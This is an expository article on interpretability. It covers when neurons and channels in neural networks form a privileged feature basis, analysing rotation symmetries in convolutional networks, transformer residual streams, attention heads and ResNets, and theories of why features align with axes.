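# Feature bases in neural networks: when channels and neurons line up with features, and when they do not

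## What a feature basis is and why the choice matters

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input, or for one position in that input, is called its activation vector. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained network has learned, and they look in these vectors for properties of the input, such as whether a picture contains a curve or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A property that the network represents is called a feature. A feature basis is a set of directions, one per feature, that lets a researcher describe an activation vector by how much of each feature it contains.

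The obvious candidate for a feature basis is the set of axes the computer uses to store activations, with one axis for each number. Bird (2025) says in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* that authors typically define each of these axes as a neuron and often suggest that its response represents a concept a human could name. Bird adds that it is unclear whether trained networks have this structure. The answer depends on the part of the network and on the exact claim being made.

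### The same points on turned axes

Take a layer that produces only two numbers, and suppose that it represents two features of a drawn line, curvature and redness, each with a strength between 0 and 2. In the convenient case the first number, a, is the curvature and the second, b, is the redness. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and leave the points where they are. The new coordinates are

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

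| Line | Original axes (a, b) | Turned axes (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| curved and grey | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| straight and red | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| curved and red | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |

The new coordinates keep all the information. The old values can be recovered as a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, and the first two lines are 2.83 apart on either set of axes. But neither new coordinate corresponds to a single property. The coordinate u adds curvature and redness. The coordinate v is high for red lines and low for curved ones, and it is zero both for a line that is fully curved and fully red and for a line that is neither. Anyone who studied v alone would find it confusing, even though the layer still represents curvature and redness as clearly as before.

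Turning the axes like this is a rotation. It multiplies the activation vector x by an orthogonal matrix R, meaning that RᵀR is the identity, and it preserves every length and angle. The same operation works in any number of dimensions. If the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, rotating each weight vector w along with the activations leaves those sums unchanged, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. As long as the network does nothing else to these numbers, its behaviour gives no reason to prefer a and b to u and v. An elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks this equivalence because it acts on each coordinate separately.

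### The vocabulary

A neuron here is a coordinate to which the network applies a nonlinear function separately from the others. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images until recently, pass small filters over the picture, using the same weights at every position. A channel is the output of one filter across all positions.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding (the vector that represents the input word or word-piece) and the outputs of all earlier layers. These outputs come from attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which expand the vector, apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate and project the result back. Because the layers read from and write to the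 stream through linear maps, its entries are in principle as arbitrary as u and v, and they are called coordinates rather than neurons.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. Such mixing can have a harmless cause. In the example above, u mixes two features only because of the choice of axes, and rotating the axes back separates the features.

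Rotating the axes cannot undo superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times in ten, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. No rotation can line up five such directions with two axes. Because the directions overlap, an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours, but this interference is less frequent when features are rarely present. Large layers can fit many more features this way, because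 the number of *almost* perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimensions.

"Feature" is the least settled of these terms. If any function of the input counts, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any that a network has discovered and we have not. Elhage, Hume and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, which is relevant here because the definition itself refers to single neurons, though only those of an imagined larger network. Bereska and Gavves instead define features as units that do not decompose into simpler independent factors.

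A feature also doesn't have to be a single direction. According to the same review, Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle takes up a plane, so a feature like that can't lie on a single axis. Most work on bases still treats features as directions, and Bereska and Gavves judge that the evidence largely supports this.

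### Why reverse engineering needs separate units

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022), an informal essay by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, begins its case for caring about feature bases with the curse of dimensionality. The volume of an input space grows exponentially with the number of its dimensions. A hundred inputs with ten settings each already have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. Testing only realistic inputs still leaves a great many, since a new object could come into view from any side of a photograph. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs, or study a network only near a single example, but neither approach explains the large network as a whole.

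People who reverse-engineer software face input spaces of the same kind, and they often succeed because a program is a finite description of what happens on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. But a reader can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y hold. Compiled programs come without variable names, so the engineer has to divide the memory into pieces and work out what each piece represents. Olah compares activations to a program's memory and weights to its instructions. A weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so understanding the weight requires understanding both activations. The researcher therefore has to break the activation vector into parts that can be understood one at a time. Olah notes exceptions, such as transformers without MLP layers, whose linearity lets researchers describe every operation in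 terms of the model's inputs and outputs without interpreting the activations in between.

Anyone who accepts the goal of reverse engineering will find it hard to deny that some decomposition is necessary, but this argument does not show that the parts lie along the stored axes. Olah supports that claim with another analogy. Processors operate on bytes, which encourages programs to keep one thing in each byte, and activation functions likewise often encourage networks to keep one feature in each neuron. The analogy is suggestive, but programmers also choose tidy layouts partly for their own convenience, as Olah notes, and no programmer laid out the activations of a trained network. Olah grants that many neurons do not fit the picture, and holds that this makes the work much harder but not impossible.

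The choice of units can greatly change how many are needed to account for a model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, fixed the rest at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They needed roughly a hundred times fewer units when the units were the neurons inside the MLP layers than when they were the coordinates of those layers' output vectors. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

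An MLP layer's output is a linear function of its neurons' values, so the two counts describe the same computation in different terms. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the neurons do better because the nonlinearity makes their axes special. The experiment does not isolate this effect, because the step from neurons to output also compresses the vector into fewer dimensions, which a rotation would not do.

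Researchers were asking whether single units carry meanings long before transformers. Neuroscientists have joked since about 1969 about the "grandmother neuron", a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a scheme with one unit per entity local. They argued for distributed schemes, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities, partly because such schemes generalise without any added mechanism. For example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do, because the two animals have similar patterns. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that single units stand for "subsymbols", which are finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. Some of the disagreement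 is about terminology. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes codes that combine independent features, such as a colour and a shape, from codes in superposition, and treats codes that are just rotated local codes as a trivial case. The 45-degree example is a rotated local code, so it is distributed only in that trivial sense.

### Privilege, alignment and recurrence

People who say that a network "has meaningful neurons" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

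A basis is privileged if the network treats its axes specially, so that a rotated set would not work equally well. One can often check this from the architecture alone, but training can also privilege axes that the architecture does not. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) reports that the coordinates of the residual stream, which should in theory be arbitrary, are not arbitrary in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting weights during training.

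Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if each feature lies along an axis, meaning that its direction has a single nonzero entry, and partially basis-aligned if each direction has only a few nonzero entries. The architecture alone can't show whether a representation is aligned, so finding out requires a trained network and some way to determine what its directions mean.

Recurrence is the claim that independently trained networks arrive at the same axes, ignoring the order of the neurons. The order doesn't matter because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Recurrence is narrower than what the literature calls universality. Bereska and Gavves describe a strong form of universality, in which the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways on similar tasks, and a weak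 form, in which networks converge on analogous solutions that differ in their details. They find evidence only for the weak form. Even the strong form would not imply recurrence, because two networks could represent the same features in different directions.

Privilege does not imply alignment, and the two-number layer is enough to prove it. Give the layer a ReLU on each coordinate, and let its weights compute

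h₁ = ReLU((a + b)/√2) and h₂ = ReLU((b − a)/√2 + 2).

The axes are now privileged, since the layer applies its nonlinearity to each coordinate separately. But with strengths between 0 and 2, neither quantity inside the brackets is ever negative, so the ReLUs never change anything. The activations are the turned coordinates from the table, with 2 added to the second, and both neurons mix curvature with redness. The next layer can still recover the curvature as (h₁ − h₂ + 2)/√2. The nonlinearity's lack of effect may be a reason to doubt that training would produce such a layer, but the layer only has to be possible to serve as a counterexample.

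Superposition provides a less artificial case. A layer with two neurons and five features has privileged axes, but it cannot give each feature its own neuron, however strongly the nonlinearity favors doing so. Elhage, Hume and colleagues therefore treat privilege as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, not as proof that it is. Real networks support this view. InceptionV1, an image classifier, and large language models both have neurons with an elementwise nonlinearity. Many neurons in InceptionV1's early layers correspond to clear features such as curves, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such neurons seemed to be rare in large language models. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found do not contradict this, because a small set of neurons can be enough to control verb agreement even if each of them also responds to other things.

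## Which operations single out axes: convolutional channels and the residual stream compared

One can test whether an architecture privileges a layer's axes by rotating the layer's activation vector and checking whether changes to the surrounding weights can restore the original output on every input. If they can for every rotation, the architecture does not privilege the axes; otherwise, some operation depends on them.

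*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with the easiest case, a network of two weight matrices with nothing in between, f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any rotation matrix R, replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ rotates the hidden activations without changing the output, so the architecture does not single out any hidden axes. Real networks apply some operation between the two matrices, and whether the axes are singled out depends on that operation.

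### Convolution followed by ReLU

At each position p of an image, a convolutional network holds a vector x(p) with one number per channel. A filter covers a small window around p, for example the nine positions of a 3 × 3 square. Writing k for the offset from the centre of the window, the layer computes

y(p) = Σₖ W(k) x(p + k) + b.

Each W(k) is a matrix with a row for every output channel and a column for every input channel, so convolution acts on the channels as a sum of matrix products. Replacing every W(k) with RW(k) and b with Rb rotates the output channels. Replacing every W(k) with W(k)Rᵀ compensates for rotated input channels. Both replacements give valid filters, since a filter can hold any weights. The rotation must be the same at every position because the filter is the same at every position. Under that condition, a stack of only convolutions has no preferred channels.

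An elementwise ReLU after the convolution changes this, because its effect depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two channels have the values x = (1, −1). Applying ReLU directly gives (1, 0). Rotating x by 45 degrees anticlockwise first, which sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), gives (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating x 45 degrees clockwise instead, as in the curvature and redness example, gives (0, −1.41). ReLU reduces this to (0, 0), which stays the same when rotated back.

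No later layer can turn the new output back into the old one for every input, because rotating before the ReLU can give the same output for two inputs that the original layer keeps apart. For example, ReLU sends (−1, 1) to (0, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). After the anticlockwise rotation, these inputs become (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU sends both to (0, 0).

Brown and colleagues measured how much rotation harms a trained network. They took a small convolutional classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and randomly rotated the first layer's values just before the ReLU. They froze that layer so that it could not learn weights that cancel the rotation, retrained the rest, and then repeated the procedure one layer deeper at a time. Retraining did not undo the effect of the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers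 had random, untrained weights.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment that controls for the possibility that any large disturbance would do the same harm. In some runs they applied a random rotation, and in others they shuffled the channels and multiplied each by a random positive number. After they fine-tuned the later layers, the shuffled and rescaled networks had lost much less accuracy than the rotated ones.

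### The symmetries that survive ReLU

Godfrey and colleagues chose that control because shuffling and positive rescaling are exactly the changes that a ReLU layer permits. They define the permitted changes for an elementwise function σ as the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. Applying A before the nonlinearity is then the same as applying B after it, so the next layer's weights can cancel the change. For ReLU these are the matrices of the form A = PD, where P reorders the coordinates and D multiplies each one by a positive number.

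These matrices work because swapping two neurons before an elementwise function gives the same result as swapping them after it, and because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) whenever a is positive. One can therefore double the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. A negative factor fails because ReLU(−x) is not a multiple of ReLU(x).

To show that nothing else works, Godfrey and colleagues compare slopes. Differentiating both sides of the condition with respect to xⱼ gives

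σ′((Ax)ᵢ) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(xⱼ).

If row i of A mixes xⱼ with another coordinate xₖ, we can hold xⱼ fixed at a positive value and change xₖ until (Ax)ᵢ crosses zero. The slope on the left then jumps between 0 and 1, but the right-hand side depends only on xⱼ and does not change. So each row of A can have only one nonzero entry, and since A is invertible, these entries fall in different columns. A therefore only reorders and rescales the coordinates.

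Of these matrices, only the reorderings are also rotations, because rescaling by anything other than 1 changes lengths. The same argument applies to every elementwise function that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points. These functions differ only in which rescalings they permit. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, permits the same rescalings as ReLU. The sigmoid and GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in transformers, permit none.

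A theorem in the same paper gives the converse. If ReLU's symmetries map a finite set of directions onto itself, then every direction in the set points along an axis, either positively or negatively. So one could recover the axes from the symmetries alone, without knowing how the computer stores the numbers. This makes the axes "privileged" in about as strong a sense as one could want, though it does not show that features lie along them.

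### Other operations that act channel by channel

Max pooling would make channels special even without ReLU. It shrinks an image by keeping each channel's largest value in a small window. Suppose two neighbouring positions hold (1, 0) and (0, 1). Max pooling gives (1, 1). If both vectors are first rotated by 45 degrees anticlockwise, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Max pooling then gives (0.71, 0.71), which rotates back to (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). Average pooling is linear and has no such effect.

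Batch normalisation depends on the axes during training, when it subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. Suppose two uncorrelated channels have standard deviations of 10 and 1. The division brings both to 1. If one first rotates the channels by 45 degrees, both new channels have a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the division shrinks them equally, and rotating back gives standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.14, still ten to one. A finished network normally uses fixed averages in place of batch statistics, which makes the whole operation a constant scaling and shift that one can merge into the preceding convolution. After training, then, only the ReLU singles out channels. Batch normalisation also has its own scaling symmetry, as Godfrey and colleagues note, because the division cancels any positive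 factor applied to an input channel.

Depthwise convolution singles out the channel axes even though it is entirely linear. It gives each channel its own filter and never mixes channels, so every W(k) in the formula for convolution is diagonal. A rotated version would need the matrices RW(k)Rᵀ, which have off-diagonal entries unless the filters are all alike, and the layer has no weights for those entries. A linear layer therefore has rotational freedom only if its weights can form any matrix.

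### The residual stream

In a transformer, let x be the residual stream's vector at one position, xₛ the vector at position s, and n the normalisation that comes before each layer. The current standard arrangement computes

z = x + Σₕ Oₕ Σₛ aₕₛ Vₕ n(xₛ)

x_next = z + W_out σ(W_in n(z) + b_in) + b_out.

The first line is attention. Each head h uses a matrix Vₕ to read a value vector from every position s it can access, weights these vectors by aₕₛ, and writes the sum back through Oₕ. The weights come from comparing a query Qₕn(x) with keys Kₕn(xₛ) and add up to one. The second line is the MLP layer.

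Now rotate the stream, assuming for the moment that normalisation lets the rotation through, so that n(Rx) = Rn(x). The change takes four steps.

1. Multiply every embedding vector by R, so that the stream starts out as Rx.
2. Replace every matrix that reads the stream (Qₕ, Kₕ, Vₕ and W_in) with itself times Rᵀ. The MLP layer then computes W_inRᵀRn(z) = W_in n(z), exactly as before, and so do the queries, keys and values.
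3. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream (Oₕ and W_out), and the bias b_out, by R. Each layer now adds a rotated version of its old output, and Rx + Ry = R(x + y), so the stream remains a rotated copy of the old one.
4. Multiply the final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next word, by Rᵀ on the right.

The model's predictions are identical. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* by following the rotated vector through the network one operation at a time. The addition in step 3 forces every layer to use the same R, whereas in a plain stack of linear layers each hidden vector can have its own rotation.

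The residual stream differs from convolutional channels because a full matrix separates it from every elementwise function in the block, on the way in and on the way out. In a convolutional network, ReLU acts directly on the channels that the next layer takes as input. A lack of nonlinear functions cannot explain the difference, since the block contains many.

### What normalisation changes

Normalisation is the only operation applied to the residual stream without first multiplying it by a matrix. Without normalisation, the argument would work for any invertible matrix M, with M⁻¹ in place of Rᵀ. Elhage and colleagues make the argument in that form for word embeddings. RMSNorm, the simplest normalisation in current use, divides the vector by its length, up to a constant and learned gains. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result.

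Stretching one coordinate changes the result of normalisation, even after the stretch is undone. Let M double the first coordinate, and take x = (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The stretched vector (6, 4) has length 7.21 and normalises to (0.83, 0.55). Undoing the stretch gives (0.42, 0.55), which is 0.69 times the correct result. For x = (0, 4), the stretch has no effect, so the factor is 1. Because the error depends on the input, no fixed matrix can correct it. The argument holds only if M changes all lengths by the same factor, which leaves rotations and an overall scaling.

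LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. It then adds an offset, which can be folded into the next layer's bias. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), so *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes LayerNorm as distinguishing the all-ones direction. But that is only one direction out of thousands, and it isn't an axis. Any rotation that leaves it in place gives the same result whether applied before or after the subtraction.

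Even this restriction can be removed. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from every layer's input, so no layer uses the all-ones component. Ashkboos and colleagues remove that component by subtracting the mean from the embeddings and from every layer's output to the residual stream. The mean is then already zero when LayerNorm is applied, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm with gains.

The gains can be multiplied into the matrix that comes next, such as W_in, before the rotation is applied. This step is needed because the gains form a diagonal matrix, and a rotation would add off-diagonal entries. With gains of 2 and 1, for example, a 45-degree rotation would require a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, which a list of gains cannot express. Multiplying the gains into the next matrix does not change the computed function, so they depend on the axes only in how the weights are stored. They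 may still matter during training, when the optimiser adjusts each gain separately.

Whether the residual stream's axes are privileged depends on where the normalisation is applied. In the original transformer design, the stream passes through LayerNorm after each addition, and the normalised result continues along the skip connection. The LayerNorm gains then act on the stream directly, and no single matrix can absorb them. Unless the gains are all equal, the stream's axes are privileged, though only by a set of scale factors.

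Anthropic tested the argument on a trained 200-million-parameter model that used RMSNorm with a single shared gain. Randomly rotating all its weights changed the test loss much less than retraining from a different random seed does, and the small change came from the computer's finite precision. So the model does not need the special coordinates that trained residual streams have in practice.

### SliceGPT

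Ashkboos and colleagues shrank large language models by using the freedom to rotate the residual stream. They ran sample text through a model, collected the stream's vectors at each block, and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much of the vectors' total squared length falls along them. They then rotated the stream so that its coordinates were these components and deleted the smallest ones, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so all of the damage comes from the deletion.

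SliceGPT was originally meant to use one rotation for the whole model, but the vectors at different blocks did not line up with each other, so it gives each block its own rotation. Because each block's output is added to the skip connection, every skip connection then needs an extra matrix to convert between neighbouring rotations. Applying that matrix takes computing time, though less than slicing saves.

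At a 25% cut, OPT 66B kept 99% of its average score on question-answering and reasoning tasks. Llama-2 70B kept 96%, and 99% after some further training. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 3.32 to 4.60. The group had earlier tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest weights on the native axes, but perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the axes, because the rule for choosing what to delete also changed.

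The useful result for studying features is that a 70-billion-parameter model works just as well on axes chosen by researchers as on its original ones. It would be a mistake to treat the principal components as features, because they are ranked by variance, and a direction with little variance can carry an important property.

Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, provides another practical check on which operations single out axes. A few unusually large coordinates make it inaccurate, and rotating the vector spreads their size across the others. According to *ConQuR* (2026), engineers can merge a rotation of the residual stream into the weights in advance, but the model has to compute a rotation of the MLP layer's hidden neurons every time it runs, just before the down-projection, the matrix that writes the layer's output.

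### MLP neurons and gated MLPs

The symmetry argument explains that extra computation. One can always rotate the hidden vector after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in W_out, but *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the weights cannot fully absorb the rotation, because the elementwise function separates it from W_in. MLP neurons are in the same position as convolutional channels after ReLU. With GELU, the only permitted change is to reorder the neurons.

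Many recent language models, including the Llama family, use gated MLPs. These compute two hidden vectors and multiply them coordinate by coordinate:

h = σ(W₁x) ∘ (W₂x),

where ∘ is the elementwise product, and a third matrix W₃ writes h to the stream. The product would single out the axes even if σ did nothing. Multiplying (1, 1) by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). Rotate both vectors by 45 degrees anticlockwise and they become (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), whose product is (0, 0).

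Gating does add one freedom. The product is linear in W₂x, so one can multiply a row of W₂ by any nonzero number, including a negative one, and divide the matching column of W₃ by the same number without changing the output. The sign of a gated neuron's value on a given input is therefore partly a convention.

### Inside an attention head

The vectors inside a plain attention head allow much freer changes of basis, and their individual coordinates have no special status. The attention weights multiply whole value vectors, so any invertible linear change to the values passes through the weighted sum, and Oₕ can undo it. Queries and keys enter the computation only through their dot product, and (Mq)·(M⁻ᵀk) = q·k for any invertible M. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both symmetries, separately for each head.

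Most current language models apply rotary position encoding (RoPE) to the queries and keys. RoPE groups a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position in the text, at a different rate for each pair. *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025) shows that, as a result, the score between a query at position p and a key at position p′ depends on their positions only through the difference p′ − p.

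A change to the queries and keys must now give the same result whether it comes before or after this turning, for every position. Mixing two pairs that turn at different speeds violates this condition. Turning a pair by a fixed extra angle meets it, because rotations in a plane can happen in either order. Scaling a pair's two coordinates by the same positive factor also meets it, if the query's scaling is the inverse of the key's. *QuantMLA* (2026) gives a short proof that these changes preserve the scores. In a head with 128 coordinates, a general rotation has 8,128 adjustable angles, and RoPE leaves 64. RoPE therefore singles out a set of planes, but the two axes within each plane remain arbitrary.

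Accounting for RoPE's limits on how a head can rotate can matter in practice. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) describes an optimiser that removes weight changes along directions that do not affect the network's function. On a small test task, a version built for RoPE's planar rotations reached an accuracy of 0.977, against 0.955 for one that assumed a head could rotate freely. The gap is modest and comes from only one task, but it favours the version built for RoPE, as expected.

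Some models also normalise queries and keys before applying RoPE, with a learned gain for each coordinate. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), if the gains have no special pattern and stay fixed, the only change of basis still allowed is to flip the signs of both coordinates in a pair together. This makes even the axes within each plane privileged. If the gains could change along with the weights, some other changes of basis might become possible again.

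### Residual networks for images

Residual vision networks, or ResNets, also have a running vector to which each block adds its output, and it is tempting to conclude that their channels are as arbitrary as a transformer's residual coordinates. Usually they are not. In the original ResNet each block computes

x_next = ReLU(x + F(x)),

where F is a short stack of convolutions. The ReLU comes after the addition and acts on the running vector itself, so the channels are privileged. The addition also ties the blocks together. Godfrey and colleagues show that reordering and positively rescaling the channels preserves the network's function if every block uses the same reordering and the same factors.

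He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved the ReLU in order to make very deep networks easier to train. In their "pre-activation" design,

x_next = x + F(ReLU(BN(x))),

where BN is batch normalisation. Nothing now acts on the sum, and the running vector passes from block to block unchanged except for additions. This improved accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10 the error of a 110-layer network fell from 6.61% to 6.37%.

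The channels of a pre-activation ResNet are privileged, even though the architecture resembles a transformer. Each block applies ReLU to the individual channels of the running vector before any convolution has mixed them, whereas a transformer normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix before applying its elementwise function. The pre-activation design therefore moves the operation that singles out channels from the running vector itself to the input of each block. He and colleagues also tried a ReLU at the end of F, just before the addition. Blocks in that version receive the vector through a convolution but can only add non-negative amounts to each channel, which again depends on the axes. That version did worse, with an error of 7.84%.

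To make a vision network's residual stream free to rotate, one has to remove the ReLU after the addition and put nothing in its place. Godfrey and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way, and it reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each block begins and ends with a convolution, apart from batch normalisation, which merges into the weights after training. A rotation reduced the number of channels that matched a human concept in the ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the modified network, as one would expect if the modified network's axes were arbitrary.

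They also found no fall in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that likewise has no activation after the addition. This result is harder to interpret because ConvNeXt's blocks begin with a depthwise convolution on the running vector. That linear operation privileges the channels, so they are not interchangeable with rotated ones even without an activation function after the addition.

The table gives the verdict for each component, counting only the operations listed for it.

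| Component | Operation that singles out axes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution alone | None | Not privileged |
| Channels after ReLU | ReLU on each channel | Privileged; reordering and positive rescaling survive |
| Channels under batch normalisation | Division by each channel's own standard deviation | Privileged during training only |
| Channels under max pooling | Maximum within each channel | Privileged |
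| Channels under depthwise convolution | A separate filter for each channel | Privileged, though the operation is linear |
| MLP hidden neurons | GELU or a similar function on each neuron | Privileged; with GELU only reordering survives |
| Gated MLP neurons | Elementwise product, plus the nonlinearity | Privileged; the sign of a neuron is arbitrary |
| Residual stream, normalisation before each layer | None once the gains join the next matrix | Not privileged; one rotation serves all layers |
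| Residual stream, normalisation after each addition | Unequal gains on the stream itself | Privileged by scale factors |
| Value vectors in attention | None | Not privileged |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | None | Not privileged |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Turning of coordinate pairs at different speeds | Planes privileged, axes within them arbitrary |
| Queries and keys with RoPE and normalisation | The same, plus fixed gains on each coordinate | Privileged; paired sign flips survive |
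| Original ResNet, running vector | ReLU after the addition | Privileged |
| Pre-activation ResNet, running vector | Batch normalisation and ReLU as each block reads | Privileged |
| ResNet-50 without ReLU after the addition | Batch normalisation, during training | Not privileged once trained |

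## Theories of why features would settle on privileged axes

A ReLU makes a layer's axes special, but the symmetry argument does not show that a trained network will put its features on them. Features will align with the axes only if something in training gives an aligned arrangement a lower loss than a mixed one, or makes it easier to reach. Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures: a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, while superposition pushes them out of alignment. This description does not settle where the pressure to align comes from or how strong it is.

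### The cost of non-negative activity

Brain cells cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, use these facts to derive an incentive against mixing independent properties in one neuron. A ReLU neuron also cannot output a negative number. If training penalises large activity as well, a neuron that mixes independent properties incurs a larger penalty than one that does not.

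If two independent factors, a and b, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, each has mean 0 and variance 1/3. A neuron that represents a alone needs an offset of 1 to stay non-negative, so the aligned code is a + 1 and b + 1. The mean square of a quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, so each neuron has a mean square of 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and the pair has a total of 8/3.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Their variances are still 1/3. But because the factors are independent, a and b are sometimes both close to −1, which brings the first neuron close to −√2. The second gets equally low when b is near −1 and a is near 1. Each neuron therefore needs an offset of √2, which makes its mean square 1/3 + 2 = 7/3 and the pair's total 14/3. The rotated code carries the same information as the original, but its total mean square is 75% higher.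 If neurons could go negative, neither code would need an offset and both totals would be 2/3.

The general result covers any linear code z = Me + c, where e holds independent factors with mean 0, variance σ² and range −r to r, M is a matrix of mixing weights and c is the list of offsets. To exclude the code that is always zero, Whittington and colleagues fix the total variance of the neurons at some value C. With the smallest offsets that keep every neuron non-negative, the mean squared activity is

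(1 + r²/σ²)C + r² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if each row of M has at most one nonzero entry, meaning each neuron depends on at most one factor. In the example, the second term equals 2, which is the whole difference between 14/3 and 8/3. The second term can still be zero when several neurons represent the same factor.

A second theorem covers a network that receives only a linear mixture of the factors and must reconstruct that mixture from its neurons. If the factors' directions in the mixture are perpendicular and equally long, and the total size of the read-out weights is fixed, the optimal linear code again has at most one factor per neuron.

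Whittington and colleagues also trained networks on six independent factors scrambled by a random rotation. The hidden neurons separated the factors when their activity had to be non-negative and both activity and weights were penalized. Removing any one of these constraints left the neurons mixed. ReLU networks with five hidden layers separated the factors in every layer, but when the researchers cubed the inputs, only the later layers separated them. The early layers had to undo the cubing, so their activity could not be linear in the factors.

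### Where the cost argument breaks down

Independence matters because the most extreme values determine the offsets. Suppose that a and b are never extreme together, and that they fall evenly over the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 1. The aligned code still needs offsets of 1, which give a total mean squared activity of 7/3, while the rotated code needs offsets of only 1/√2, which give 4/3. The axes that minimize activity now follow the shape of the data, even if a and b are the properties a person would name. Whittington and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of rodent navigation. Separate cells came to represent the animal's location and its position relative to objects when the objects moved between environments, but the cells mixed the two when the objects always stayed in the same places.

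The assumption that the code is linear matters even more. The published version of the second theorem left it out, and a later correction, which credits Jacob Zavatone-Veth with spotting the error, shows that the theorem is false without it. Write u and v for the rotated factors and use four neurons:

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v).

Subtracting the second from the first recovers u, and likewise for v, so no neuron needs an offset. Every neuron mixes both original factors, yet the code's activity penalty is 2/3, half the 4/3 of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same total size. The linear code's penalty is 4/3 here rather than 8/3 because larger read-out weights allow smaller activities. No non-negative code with read-out weights of that total size has a lower penalty.

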